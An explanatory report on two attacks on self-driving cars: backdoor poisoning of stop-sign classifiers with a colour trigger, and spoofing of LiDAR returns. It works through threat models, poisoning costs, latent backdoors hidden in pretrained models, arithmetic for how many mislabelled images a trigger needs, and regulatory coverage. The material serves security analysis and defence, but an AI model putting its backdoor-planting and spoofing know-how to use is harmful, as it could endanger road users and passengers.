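# Poisoned stop-sign training and spoofed LiDAR returns: two attacks on autonomous vehicles

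## How an automated car reads a stop sign and measures distance

Data poisoning and LiDAR spoofing can make an automated car misperceive the road. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the images that the car's sign-reading software learns from. The attacker can tie the resulting fault to a background colour, so that the software reads stop signs correctly until that colour appears in the image, then mistakes the stop sign for a different sign. In LiDAR spoofing, an attacker sends laser pulses into the car's LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, causing it to report an obstacle at a false distance. Both attacks work without tampering with the brakes or steering, because the driving software acts on a wrong description of the road.

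Most research on such attacks assumes that the car's software is a chain of separate modules. In *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) divide this chain into a sensing layer that collects raw data, a perception layer whose neural networks turn the data into objects and positions, and a decision layer that sets speed and steering. The paper also describes "end-to-end" systems, in which a single network computes steering angle and speed from sensor data. This section follows the modular design because it shows where an error can enter and where a later module can stop it.

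### From camera image to braking

A forward-facing camera delivers a stream of still images, or frames. In each frame, a neural network called a detector draws a box around anything that resembles a sign. A classifier then assigns the contents of the box to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "stop" or "speed limit 45". One network can do both jobs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) distinguish one-stage detectors such as YOLO, which find and name objects in a single fast pass, from two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, which first propose regions and then classify them, and have a reputation for accuracy. An experiment that tests only a classifier, on pictures already cropped to the sign, does not show what a detector would have done with the full scene.

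Tracking software links the boxes from successive frames into one object, so one misread frame among many correct ones does not necessarily change the outcome. According to Wang and colleagues, ordinary tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds, but they found that some production cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it.

The software may also consult a high-definition map, a detailed digital record that Deng and colleagues describe as holding lanes, signs and obstacles. If the map shows a stop sign at the junction, the car has a second source of information when the camera fails. The planning module then combines the sign with the car's position and the surrounding traffic to compute a path that ends at the stop line. A controller converts the path into a brake command. A classifier's error can therefore make the car drive through the junction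 without stopping only if neither tracking nor any map check corrects it.

The classifier acquires its ability from labelled images. Developers collect photographs of signs, and people attach the correct class, the label, to each one. A training program then adjusts the network's parameters, a large set of numbers written together as θ, until the network's outputs agree with the labels as far as possible. In symbols, training searches for the θ that makes the following average small:

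(1/N) · Σ J(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here x_i is the i-th of N training images, y_i is its label, f_θ(x_i) is the network's output for that image, and J is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the label. The formula does not include any requirement to use the octagon or the word STOP, so the classifier can learn to use any image features that lower the loss, including ones unrelated to signs.

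Deng and colleagues describe developers who train and verify their models on cloud servers, then install them in vehicles by over-the-air update. A fault introduced during training that passes verification could reach every car that receives the update.

### From laser pulse to braking

A LiDAR sends out a short pulse of laser light in a known direction and detects the light that comes back. A pulse that the sensor accepts as the echo of its own is called a return. The time between sending the pulse and receiving the return, called the time of flight, is used to calculate the distance to the reflecting surface. A later section derives the formula. The distance and direction together give the position of one point in space.

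The sensor repeats this measurement many times across its field of view, and the points from one scan form a point cloud. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, list the common ways to cover the field: a rotating assembly that scans all around the car, tiny steered mirrors, an optical phased array that steers the beam with no moving parts, and a "flash" design that lights the whole scene with one pulse. Some LiDARs measure a shift in the light's phase instead of timing a pulse.

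Each LiDAR point consists of three coordinates and often an intensity, the strength of the reflected light. A point doesn't identify the object it came from, so an obstacle detector has to infer the presence of a car or a pedestrian from the arrangement of many points. Deng and colleagues name VoxelNet and PointRCNN as two neural networks that do this. The remaining steps resemble those for camera data. Tracking follows the object from scan to scan, a prediction module extrapolates its motion, and the planner triggers braking if the object is in the car's path or seems about to enter it.

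These later steps can stop a false obstacle or make its effects worse. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, traced how a forged vehicle in the LiDAR data could lead to hard braking. In the simplest case, the false vehicle appears directly in front of the car and the planner reacts at once. They consider this difficult in practice against modern sensors and robust detectors, because the object must be spoofed closer than about 5 metres. They consider a second route more feasible, in which the attacker maintains a moving false object at medium range over many scans, the tracker accepts it, and the prediction module projects its motion into the car's path. Their analysis draws on published attacks and expert judgement about how modules connect, so they identify plausible routes but do not estimate how often a real car would brake.

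### Sensor fusion, and which cars carry LiDAR

Cars with several kinds of sensor combine the data into one estimate of the scene, a step known as sensor fusion. Gupta and Passerone distinguish three designs by when they combine the data. Early fusion merges raw data, mid-level fusion merges features that networks extract from each sensor's data, and late fusion merges the final decisions of separate detectors.

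Suppose the LiDAR data contain a false vehicle and the camera image shows an empty road. With early or mid-level fusion, the false points enter a shared representation before any module has checked them against the camera. Late fusion keeps the two detection results separate, which makes them easier to compare, but the system still needs a rule for when they disagree. A system that brakes only when both detectors find a vehicle would ignore the false one, but also a real one that the camera missed. A system that brakes when either detector finds a vehicle would brake for the false one. Fusion helps less with a misread sign, since LiDAR can detect the plate and its position but does not measure its colour.

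Manufacturers disagree about whether a car needs LiDAR at all. Gupta and Passerone compiled sensor counts for the main systems, which they present as indicative of the 2024–2026 generations and liable to vary by vehicle and market:

| System | Cameras | LiDAR units |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, sixth-generation robotaxi system | 13 | 4 |
| Baidu Apollo RT6 robotaxi | 12 | 8 |
| Zoox robotaxi | 14 | 8–12 |
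| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | 10 or more | 1 facing forward, more in some descriptions |
| Volvo EX90 | 8 exterior | 1, absent from a later configuration |
| Tesla, Hardware 4 | 8–11 exterior | none |

Their entry for Tesla also lists a radar, but describes the system's perception as vision-only. The robotaxis in the list carry several LiDARs as well as cameras, while the sensors on privately owned cars vary. A vision-only Tesla has no LiDAR to spoof, but every system in the table has cameras and could in principle use a sign classifier trained on tampered images.

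### Poisoning, evasion and spoofing

In data poisoning, the attacker alters some of the training images x_i or their labels y_i before deployment, so training produces different parameters θ. If the resulting fault appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, the fault is called a backdoor and the feature is called the trigger. In the stop-sign attack, the trigger is a colour.

An evasion attack happens at run time, after training has fixed θ. The attacker looks for a change δ to the input x that makes f_θ(x + δ) a wrong class. The well-known stop-sign stickers are an example. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) computed a pattern of black and white patches for an already trained classifier, confined it to the surface of the sign, and shaped it to resemble graffiti. To make the pattern work on the road,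 they optimised it over many photographs taken at different distances and angles. On a real stop sign, the stickers produced the intended wrong class in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. They did not alter the training data, so their result is not evidence for or against poisoning.

When the model fails, a backdoor can look much like an evasion attack, since in both cases something visible in the scene accompanies the misreading. A colour trigger works because the attacker planted a link between the colour and the wrong class during training, which a classifier trained on clean images would normally not have. The stickers, by contrast, exploit weaknesses left by ordinary training.

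Spoofing also happens at run time, but it acts on the sensor. Deng and colleagues define it as using hardware to fabricate or inject signals while a sensor is collecting data. LiDAR spoofing falsifies the point cloud before any neural network receives it, without changing the road or the obstacle detector's parameters. Usage varies somewhat in the literature. Gupta and Passerone present some LiDAR spoofing as a form of evasion because both corrupt the input to a finished model. The distinction is still useful because the defences differ. A LiDAR manufacturer can try to make the sensor reject light from other sources, but changing the sensor will not remove a backdoor from a classifier.

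### Two meanings of "background colour"

In work on images, "background" usually means whatever surrounds the object, such as sky, foliage or a brick wall. Eykholt and colleagues use the word this way when they point out that an attacker cannot manipulate the background imagery of a physical road sign or count on it staying the same as the camera moves. The surround colour is the colour of this region.

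Road-sign engineers use the same word for part of the sign itself. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) publishes the national manual for road signs, the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD). A table in its 11th edition, of December 2023, lists sign colours under "Legend", for the words or symbols, and "Background", for the field on which they stand. The manual's chapter covering stop signs, FHWA's *Regulatory Signs, Barricades, and Gates* (2023), leaves their colours to a companion set of drawings. The stop-sign drawing in FHWA's *2024 SHS Release 3 Regulatory Warning TTC School Signs* (2024) specifies a white legend, a white border and a red background. The current version of the manual is FHWA's *11th Edition of the MUTCD with Revision 1* (2025).

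The red field of a stop sign is its sign-face colour, as distinct from the surround colour, which the camera sees behind the sign. An attack would work differently depending on which of the two is the trigger. The US standard requires a red face, so to use another face colour as the trigger, someone must repaint, cover or replace the sign, and a passer-by might notice. A surround colour can occur without anyone touching the sign, for example when the camera sees it against a blue sky, but it can also disappear as the car approaches and the view behind the sign changes. An experiment on one kind of colour therefore does not show what would happen with the other.

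### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Studies of poisoning normally report clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the share of untampered test inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that produce the error the attacker intended.

In an invented example, a poisoned classifier labels 960 of 1,000 ordinary sign images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 96%. Testers then show it 200 images of stop signs with the trigger colour. It labels 170 of them "speed limit", as the attacker intended, 10 "yield" and 20 "stop". The attack success rate is 170 out of 200, or 85%. It would be 180 out of 200, or 90%, if the testers counted every misreading as a success. A classifier trained on clean data might also score 96% on the ordinary images, in which case the developers could not detect the poisoning from clean accuracy alone. The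 testers can also show this clean classifier the 200 trigger images. If it misread many of them too, the colour itself would be making the signs hard to read, and the testers could not attribute the whole 85% to poisoning.

The two numbers also appear in studies of evasion. One of the classifiers that Eykholt and colleagues attacked was 95.7% accurate on its ordinary test set. Their stickers fooled it in 80% of stationary test conditions and 87.5% of frames taken from a moving car.

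An attack's success rate per frame differs from its success rate per junction, because a car classifies the sign in many frames as it approaches. If an attack succeeded in 90% of frames, each independently of the others, and the car classified the sign in ten frames, the chance of misreading all ten would be 0.9 to the tenth power, about 35%. The true figure could be well above that, because real frames are not independent and a pattern that works in one is likely to work in the next. How many misread frames it takes before the car fails to stop depends on the tracking software and on any memory or map it uses.

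## Who could carry out each attack, and what they would need

Someone poisoning a sign classifier works on its training data far from any road, perhaps months before the first misread sign, while someone spoofing a LiDAR needs the car in view. These differences are part of a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows, can access and can do, and when. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by the stage of a model's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The table uses similar headings and adds reach, cost and traces.

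| | Poisoned stop-sign training | LiDAR spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The car reads a stop sign as another sign when the trigger colour is present | The car reacts to a false obstacle, or misses a real one |
| Access | Training images, labels or a pretrained model, and later the scene around the sign | Line of sight to the car's LiDAR |
| Knowledge | Where the developer gets its data, and how it crops and labels them | How the sensor times its pulses, and often how the detection software works |
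| Timing | Before or during training, then again when the car reaches the sign | While the car is in view |
| Reach | Every car that runs the model, wherever the colour appears with a stop sign | Cars in the beam |
| Cost | Tens of dollars for a small share of some public image sets; hard to price for an insider | Equipment, and a person or vehicle near each target |
| Traces | Altered images or labels, and a fault that the developer can reproduce | Nothing on the road; false points in any scan that the car saves |

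### Routes into training data

To plant a colour trigger, the attacker must add training examples that link the colour to the wrong class. An insider or a labelling contractor can attach wrong labels, which is called dirty-label poisoning. An attacker who can only supply images or alter street scenes usually depends on someone else to label the images correctly, and so is limited to clean-label poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues consider the clean-label attacker more realistic, but clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples.

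The best cost figures are for poisoning public datasets. Many of the largest image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If the owner of a listed address lets the domain name expire, anyone can buy it and put a new image at the old address. People who download the dataset afterwards receive the new image with the old caption. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each contain several hundred million captioned images. With $1,000, a buyer could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets they studied.

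The buyer cannot change the captions but can choose domains by caption, and a new image that does not match its old caption acts as a wrongly labelled example. Carlini and colleagues tested this on a private copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the set, and trained a model on the result. The attack succeeded 60% of the time in making the model misclassify one chosen image. The 60% is not an estimate for the stop-sign attack, because a colour trigger must work on many pictures of many stop signs.

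They also measured how many people such an attack could reach. They bought expired domains listed in each dataset, returned an error message in place of every image, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that a hostile owner could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for domains whose owner and images had both changed, and the only match belonged to a domain speculator serving advertisements. They found no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

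Maintainers can prevent this attack by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that no longer matches if the file changes. The maintainers of six of the datasets added such checks after the researchers' warning. The $60 price also tells us little about the cost of attacking a developer that trains only on its own road photographs, because poisoned web images could reach that developer's cars only through a network that someone else had already trained on those images.

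A labelling contractor controls the labels but usually not the images. That may be enough for a colour trigger, because an annotator could wait for photographs in which a stop sign already stands in front of the chosen colour and label those as speed-limit signs. A developer that has two people label each image independently would catch most of these errors, and its records would show who made them.

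Employees who manage the data can change images and labels, and may also be able to skip the checks. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) argues that an ordinary backdoor attack is unlikely in practice unless the attacker is an employee responsible for training or an outside supplier of training data. The web-scale study weakens that argument for models trained on web images, but the argument still applies to a company that collects and labels its own.

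If a developer trains on images that customers' cars send back, a customer could submit poisoned images with little effort by driving past an altered scene repeatedly. The customer does not decide which images the developer keeps or what labels they get, and would not know whether any poisoned images entered the training set. The developer might select images because the current model is unsure about them, which would favour odd scenes but also give the developer reason to look at them closely.

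An attacker can also alter the street where a developer's own cars collect data, without touching a computer. But annotators will label the resulting photographs correctly, so a coloured board behind stop signs would teach the classifier to associate that colour with stop signs. To make the classifier mistake a stop sign for another sign, such as a speed-limit sign, the attacker would have to put the colour behind signs of that other class and hope that the classifier comes to rely on the colour more than on the sign's shape. A later section describes an experiment with billboards.

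### A pretrained model that carries the fault

Few developers train a large network from scratch. Most use transfer learning, adapting a "teacher" network that another organisation has trained to their own task. The developer copies the teacher's layers, replaces the last one, and trains only the final layers of the new "student" on its own images, leaving the earlier layers frozen. Yao and colleagues showed that a fault in those frozen layers, which they call a latent backdoor, can pass to the student even if all the student's training images and labels are clean.

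The attacker retrains the teacher so that a frozen layer produces almost the same output for an image with the trigger as for an ordinary photograph of the target class. The later layers receive only this output, so they will tend to put both images in the same class, whatever weights the developer's training gives them. Before release, the attacker removes the target class from the classes the teacher can output. The fault then has no effect until a developer builds a student that includes this class, and testing the teacher's classifications cannot reveal it.

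In the traffic-sign test, the teacher classified German signs into 43 classes and the student classified US signs into 17. For the target class, the attacker had only a handful of smartphone photographs of stop signs on a US street. The student classified 100% of the test images with the trigger as stop signs, and its clean accuracy was 88.8%. With a single photograph, the attack's average success rate was 67.1%. In a companion test that used target photographs from the US sign dataset, the student's clean accuracy was 85.6%, compared with 84.7% for a student of an untampered teacher, so the developer would not have noticed the attack from that figure.

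The result shows that an attacker could compromise a sign classifier through a pretrained model, but it does not show that a colour trigger would still work in the final classifier. Yao and colleagues used a small square patch in the corner of the image, with a pattern computed to suit the target class. Patches with random patterns succeeded less than 20% of the time, and a plain colour behind a sign gives the attacker far less to adjust than a patch does. Their attack caused the opposite error, making the classifier mistake other signs for stop signs, which would make a car stop needlessly. They added the trigger to image files, so they did not test what a camera would record on the road.

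The attack also depends on which layers the developer retrains. In a face-recognition test with a 16-layer network, the researchers put the fault in the 14th layer. When the student's training also updated any earlier layer, the attack success rate fell to zero. A car manufacturer with millions of road images could retrain the whole network, but a smaller firm with a few thousand might lose accuracy by doing so. The attacker can influence this choice, because whoever publishes a teacher normally recommends which layers to freeze.

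### The colour has to be there when the car arrives

Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. For a car, the test data are whatever its camera sees as it approaches the junction. The attacker must therefore place the trigger colour there or choose a colour that is already there.

If the trigger is a colour that is common behind stop signs, such as sky blue, the attacker doesn't have to visit the junction, but the colour will also be common in the developer's tests. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer tests a model on 1,000 photographs of stop signs and that the backdoor works in 85% of the photographs with the trigger colour. If 50 photographs have the colour, the model will misread about 42 of them, and a developer who checks accuracy for each class should notice. If only one has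 it, the model will make at most one extra mistake. An attacker who chooses a rare colour to hide the backdoor from the developer will have to bring that colour to the sign, because it is unlikely to be there already.

The trigger also has to survive the car's image processing. If the software crops each image tightly around the octagon before classifying it, little of the surround colour reaches the classifier. A poisoner who does not know this could plant a backdoor that never works on the road. A colour on the sign's face would survive the crop, but the attacker would have to alter the sign itself. In either case, the colour must stay in view for as many frames as the software needs to reach a final classification.

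### Spoofing from the roadside or from another vehicle

The LiDAR attacker does not need access to the developer's data. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) aimed to make a car perceive a false obstacle about 5 metres ahead. They wrote that an attacker might want to make a moving car brake suddenly, which could injure its passengers or cause a rear-end collision, or to keep a car waiting at a red light from moving when the light changes, which could block the junction.

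Cao and colleagues considered two positions for an attacker spoofing LiDAR returns. In the first, the attacker sets up a device at the roadside that sends laser pulses at passing cars. The attacker can choose the location and prepare in advance, but each car is in view only briefly and moves across the device's line of aim. In the second, the attacker drives in the same lane as the target or the next one. At similar speeds the target stays in view for longer and its relative position changes more slowly, but other drivers and the target's own cameras can see the attacker's vehicle. In both positions the laser light must reach the LiDAR's receiver, so a truck or parked van in between stops the attack. Cao and colleagues suggest that cameras with object-tracking software could do the aiming. A later section covers attempts to hit moving cars.

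The attacker also has to know the LiDAR's timing. A LiDAR accepts returns only during a short interval after each pulse, so a false pulse outside that interval has no effect. The sensor that Cao and colleagues attacked fires in a consistent sequence, so their equipment could detect one pulse and time false returns for the firings that followed. An attacker who identifies a car's LiDAR model could buy the same one and practise on it. Randomised firing and pulse fingerprinting are meant to make this knowledge less useful. On a robotaxi with several LiDARs, a second sensor may cover the same stretch of road and detect no object there.

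The attacker also needs knowledge of the detection software, because its neural network must classify the false points as an object. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's design. A black-box attacker has little or none, but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Cao and colleagues assumed white-box access to Baidu Apollo, whose code is public. Their first spoofing patterns did not use this knowledge, and Apollo detected no obstacle.

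They argue that an attacker could learn as much about a closed system by reverse engineering it. This is plausible but could take far more skill than sending the pulses, and it raises the cost of a first attack well above the price of the equipment. The results would then work against every car running the same software, at least until an update. Vassilev and colleagues describe an easier approach for attacks on machine learning in general. The attacker trains a substitute model, designs the attack on it, and relies on different models making similar mistakes. Whether this works for LiDAR depends on how far detectors share weaknesses, which a later section discusses.

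### Why not just remove the sign?

An attacker could make a car miss a stop sign by taking the sign down, or make it brake by throwing a box into its path. Neither method requires any knowledge of neural networks or lasers. The box also has a technical advantage over a spoofed obstacle, because the car's cameras detect it too and sensor fusion will not reject it. These simpler methods are enough for an attacker who wants a single collision at a single junction and does not mind leaving evidence.

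One update can carry a poisoned model to a whole fleet, while a vandal has to visit every junction and a LiDAR spoofing device affects only the cars within its beam. Poisoning's advantage shrinks if the attacker must also put the trigger colour at each sign, since that takes as many visits as removing the signs would. The advantage is greatest for colours already present at many stop signs, but these are also the most likely to expose the fault in testing.

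Both attacks give the attacker some deniability, though less than it may seem. Removing a stop sign leaves evidence that somebody interfered, whereas a car that drives past a standing sign appears to have made an ordinary software error. But investigators who have the car's images can run them through the model, change the colour, and see whether the error disappears. If it does, they have reason to search the training data, and an altered file or a purchased domain name may lead to a person. Spoofing leaves no object behind, and Cao and colleagues call it stealthy because the pulses are invisible and the equipment is small. But if the car stored its LiDAR scans and camera images, the scans will contain an obstacle that is missing from the images.

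The two attacks differ most clearly from vandalism in their timing. A box left in the road stops whichever car comes first and stays there until someone moves it. A spoofer can let a hundred cars pass, choose one, and stop sending pulses a few seconds later. That matters if the attacker is targeting a particular passenger or wants to make one company's cars brake repeatedly without visible cause. Poisoning takes effect after a long delay, so a contractor who changed the labels may have left by the time a car misreads a sign. But the poisoner loses control, because the developer decides when to train and release the model and may accidentally remove the fault when it retrains on new data.

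### How NIST and the United Nations classify the attacks

NIST's taxonomy classifies the stop-sign attack as backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023), or as a clean-label backdoor (NISTAML.021) if all the labels are correct. Both are integrity violations, in which the attacker makes the system produce wrong outputs of their choosing. Vassilev and colleagues place latent backdoors under the same heading, so the classification also applies when the backdoor comes from a pretrained model.

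The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has no class for LiDAR spoofing and mentions LiDAR only as a type of image data. The nearest class is evasion (NISTAML.022), which has a subclass for black-box evasion (NISTAML.025). Evasion fits well when an attacker shapes false points to deceive a neural network, as Cao and colleagues did, but less well when the attacker only makes the sensor report a wrong distance, since that error arises in the sensor. The black-box subclass also assumes that the attacker can query the model and see its outputs, which a person at the roadside normally cannot do.

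The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets the cybersecurity requirements that a manufacturer must meet before an approval authority will approve a type of vehicle. Part A of its Annex 5 lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, but does not name poisoned training data or LiDAR spoofing.

Several entries could cover a poisoned model. Entry 1.1 covers staff who abuse their access to back-end servers, entry 12.3 covers software manipulated before an otherwise sound update, and entry 27.1 covers hardware or software built to enable an attack. But "software" suggests code, and a manufacturer could check its code and update process thoroughly and still ship a classifier trained on altered photographs.

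For LiDAR, entry 16.3 lists interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors", which arguably includes firing laser pulses at the sensor. The mitigation UNECE pairs with it, security controls on systems with remote access, would not keep light out of a receiver. Entry 32.1 includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, for example with a magnet near a gearbox sensor. Entry 4.1, on spoofing, concerns false messages, for instance from other vehicles or satellite navigation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted an amendment to improve the explanations and examples for spoofing threats. The current text includes that amendment and still requires the car to verify that messages are authentic, which an ordinary LiDAR cannot do with a pulse of light.

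Manufacturers must still consider both attacks despite these omissions. Paragraph 7.3.3 requires an exhaustive risk assessment that covers the listed threats "as well as any other relevant risk", and paragraph 7.3.2 requires manufacturers to manage risks from suppliers, which would include a labelling firm or the publisher of a pretrained model. Manufacturers must also equip their vehicles to support forensic analysis of attempted or successful attacks, but the regulation does not specify that they keep LiDAR scans or camera images. Without those records, an investigator would find it hard to tell a spoofed obstacle from a sensor fault.

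## Why a classifier can learn a background colour

Training rewards any feature that lowers the loss, even a background colour. If most training pictures of stop signs against turquoise are labelled "speed limit", turquoise helps the classifier predict that label. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) notes that a model can improve its score with any correlation between images and labels that generalises to the test set. Developers usually draw the test set from the same collection as the training set, so a correlation peculiar to that collection appears in both, and testing does not expose it. Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which the classifier relies on a feature that predicts the label in the collected images but may not do so on the road.

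### A worked example: 200 turquoise images

Suppose a developer has 10,000 images of stop signs, all correctly labelled, and 50 of them have a turquoise surround. An attacker adds 150 more stop signs with turquoise surrounds and labels them "speed limit". Now 150 of the 200 images with turquoise surrounds, or 75%, have the wrong label.

Let p be the probability that the classifier gives to "speed limit" when it receives a turquoise-surround stop sign. A common choice of loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labelled class. Averaged over the group, it is

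−0.75 · ln(p) − 0.25 · ln(1 − p)

This is smallest when p equals 0.75, the share of "speed limit" labels. The classifier outputs its most probable class, which is "speed limit".

A classifier can greatly reduce its loss by using the background colour. If it recognises stop signs but ignores the background, the best it can do is give "speed limit" a probability of about 1.5% for every stop sign, which results in a total loss of about 781 on the 10,150 images. If it uses the background, it can give "speed limit" a probability of 75% when the background is turquoise and almost zero otherwise, which reduces the total loss to about 112. The octagon cannot be used to achieve this reduction, because every image in the set contains one.

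A clean test set with the original mix would barely show the fault. Only 0.5% of its stop signs have a turquoise surround, so if the classifier misreads all of them and nothing else, its accuracy falls by half a percentage point on stop signs and by less over all sign classes.

If the attacker adds only 40 images, 40 of the 90 turquoise images (44%) are wrongly labelled. The classifier then gives "stop" a probability of 56%, so it still outputs "stop" and the attack fails. To succeed, the attacker needs more wrongly labelled images than there are clean images with the same colour. Here there are 50 clean turquoise images, so the attacker needs at least 51. An attack that uses a rare colour therefore needs few poisoned images. If the attacker chose a blue sky that appeared behind 3,000 of the 10,000 signs, the attack would need more than 3,000 images, and if it succeeded, it would lower the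 classifier's accuracy on stop signs in the clean test by 30 percentage points.

The calculation assumes that the surround colour reaches the classifier, and that training uses every image equally often, without filtering out suspect images or randomly altering colours. It also assumes that the classifier can learn an exception for turquoise and still read other signs. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) identifies this flexibility as an implicit assumption of backdoor attacks. The classifier must also treat the attacker's images and the 50 genuine ones as a single group. If the attacker pasted in the colour and left a visible edge around each sign, the classifier could learn the edge instead, and a real turquoise wall would not set off the backdoor.

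Another assumption, that the classifier follows the majority of labels in the group, often fails for large networks. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) studied networks trained until they reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, changed the labels of 30% of the cats to "object", and trained a network to separate animals from objects. The network called roughly 30% of new cats objects, whereas a classifier that followed the majority would have called them animals. When they varied the share of wrong labels in a similar test, the share of errors rose roughly in proportion, without jumping at 50%.

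If stop signs followed this pattern, the attack with 150 images would work on about 75% of turquoise-surround signs and the one with 40 images on about 44%, which would still be useful to an attacker. The pattern did not hold when the researchers stopped training early, or for a simpler network that could not tell cats from dogs. It also may not hold for a group as small as the turquoise-surround signs, which make up 2% or less of the stop signs here, whereas cats made up a tenth of the researchers' images.

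The calculation also implies that dataset size does not matter if the proportions stay the same. Yet Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) found in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that success can depend strongly on dataset size even when the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the images, and concluded that the percentage is a poor basis for comparing attacks. The threshold of 51 images therefore applies only to the idealised example, and a real attacker could need more or fewer.

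General mathematical work on triggers gives some support to the lesson about rare colours. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) treats a trigger as a shift applied to the input and shows that the best direction for the shift is the one in which clean data vary least. If clean data do not vary at all in some direction, even a tiny shift can work. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) also finds, in a simplified setting, that a poisoned model is most sensitive in directions of low variation. Changing the background to a colour that almost never occurs behind stop signs is plausibly a shift in such a direction, though neither result is about background colours.

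### Three ways to plant a colour

The worked example pairs a background colour with a wrong label. The classifier learns a strong link between the two because it cannot fit the wrong labels from the sign alone and has to use the colour.

Tight cropping weakens this design. A regular octagon fills about 83% of the smallest square that encloses it, so cropping to that square leaves only the four corners, or 17% of the picture, for the surround. The attacker may not be able to compensate by adding more poisoned images. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) tested wrong-label attacks on three collections of small images and found that trigger size influenced success more than the poisoning rate did. The triggers whose size they varied were patches, so the finding may not fully apply to surrounds. A one-stage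 detector that processes the whole scene would not lose the surround to cropping.

An attacker who used sign-face colour would add pictures of turquoise stop signs labelled "speed limit". US stop signs must be red, so the clean data would contain almost no turquoise ones, and by the arithmetic above a few mislabelled pictures could outnumber them. The colour would also remain in images cropped tightly around the sign. However, people could see the altered sign on the road, and an annotator might notice the odd colour in the training images. A classifier trained on clean data might also misread a turquoise stop sign, in which case the poisoning would gain the attacker little.

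An attacker can also pair a colour with the correct label during training and change the pairing later. *Bait and Switch* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) describes such an attack on a traffic-light classifier, using billboards in a driving simulator. While the car collects training data, the billboards show a different picture for each state of the light, and an honest annotator labels every light correctly. After training, the attacker changes which picture appears with which light, and the classifier makes more errors.

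During data collection, the attacker could put turquoise boards behind stop signs and orange boards behind speed-limit signs. An orange board behind a stop sign would then make the trained classifier more likely to answer "speed limit". Checking the labels would not reveal the attack, but the colour adds little information because the shape and lettering already predict the label. The colour helps the classifier most in images where the sign is small, blurred or partly hidden.

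Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) illustrate the difference between wrong and correct labels in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with added patterns as triggers, and their classifiers stayed about 87% accurate on ordinary images. The table gives accuracy on images with the trigger, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Labels on the poisoned images | 1.5% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
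|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (two set-ups) | 20% and 50% | 13% and 11% | not tested |
| Correct, images also distorted | 76% | 42% | not tested |
| Correct, no distortion | not tested | 72% | 52% |

The distortion is a set of small pixel changes computed to make the object harder for a model to classify, which leaves the trigger as the more useful clue. Someone placing coloured boards by the road cannot make such changes, so the last row is the closest to the roadside attack. Even with 10% of the images poisoned, the attack in that row was weaker than most of the wrong-label attacks.

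Traffic regulations already tie the colour of a sign's face to its correct label. US stop signs are red, so ordinary training data link red to "stop". Without poisoning the training data, an attacker could repaint a stop sign white, the face colour of US speed-limit signs, but this evasion attack would be conspicuous.

In the third design, the attacker makes nearly all stop signs in the training data appear against one background colour. The colour must be uncommon behind other signs, or it will not help the classifier tell them apart from stop signs. The classifier may then come to rely on that colour and miss stop signs without it. Because the fault appears when the colour is absent, and the attacker does not choose which wrong answer the classifier gives, this is not a backdoor in the usual sense.

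This takes far more data than the wrong-label design. An attacker who could only add images would need 189,000 of them to give 95% of the stop signs in the earlier example a turquoise surround. An employee who selects the training images could get a similar result with a common colour by discarding pictures that lack it. The fault would be obvious on an independent test set with the original mix, because 99.5% of the stop signs in it have surrounds other than turquoise. A test set drawn from the manipulated collection would largely hide the fault.

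The standard also sets the colour of the sign face, so nearly all stop signs in US data are red, and a classifier could learn to depend on red without an attacker poisoning the data. Such a classifier could miss a badly faded sign with no attacker involved. An attacker could exploit the dependence by covering the red face.

### Evidence that classifiers use backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues measured how much classifiers rely on unaltered backgrounds. They sorted photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection, into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle, then separated the objects from their backgrounds and recombined them. Models trained on backgrounds alone classified about 40–50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of this accuracy came from the size of the blanked-out area, which revealed the size of the object. This probably explains why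 a model trained only on objects against black still classified about 23% of background-only images correctly.

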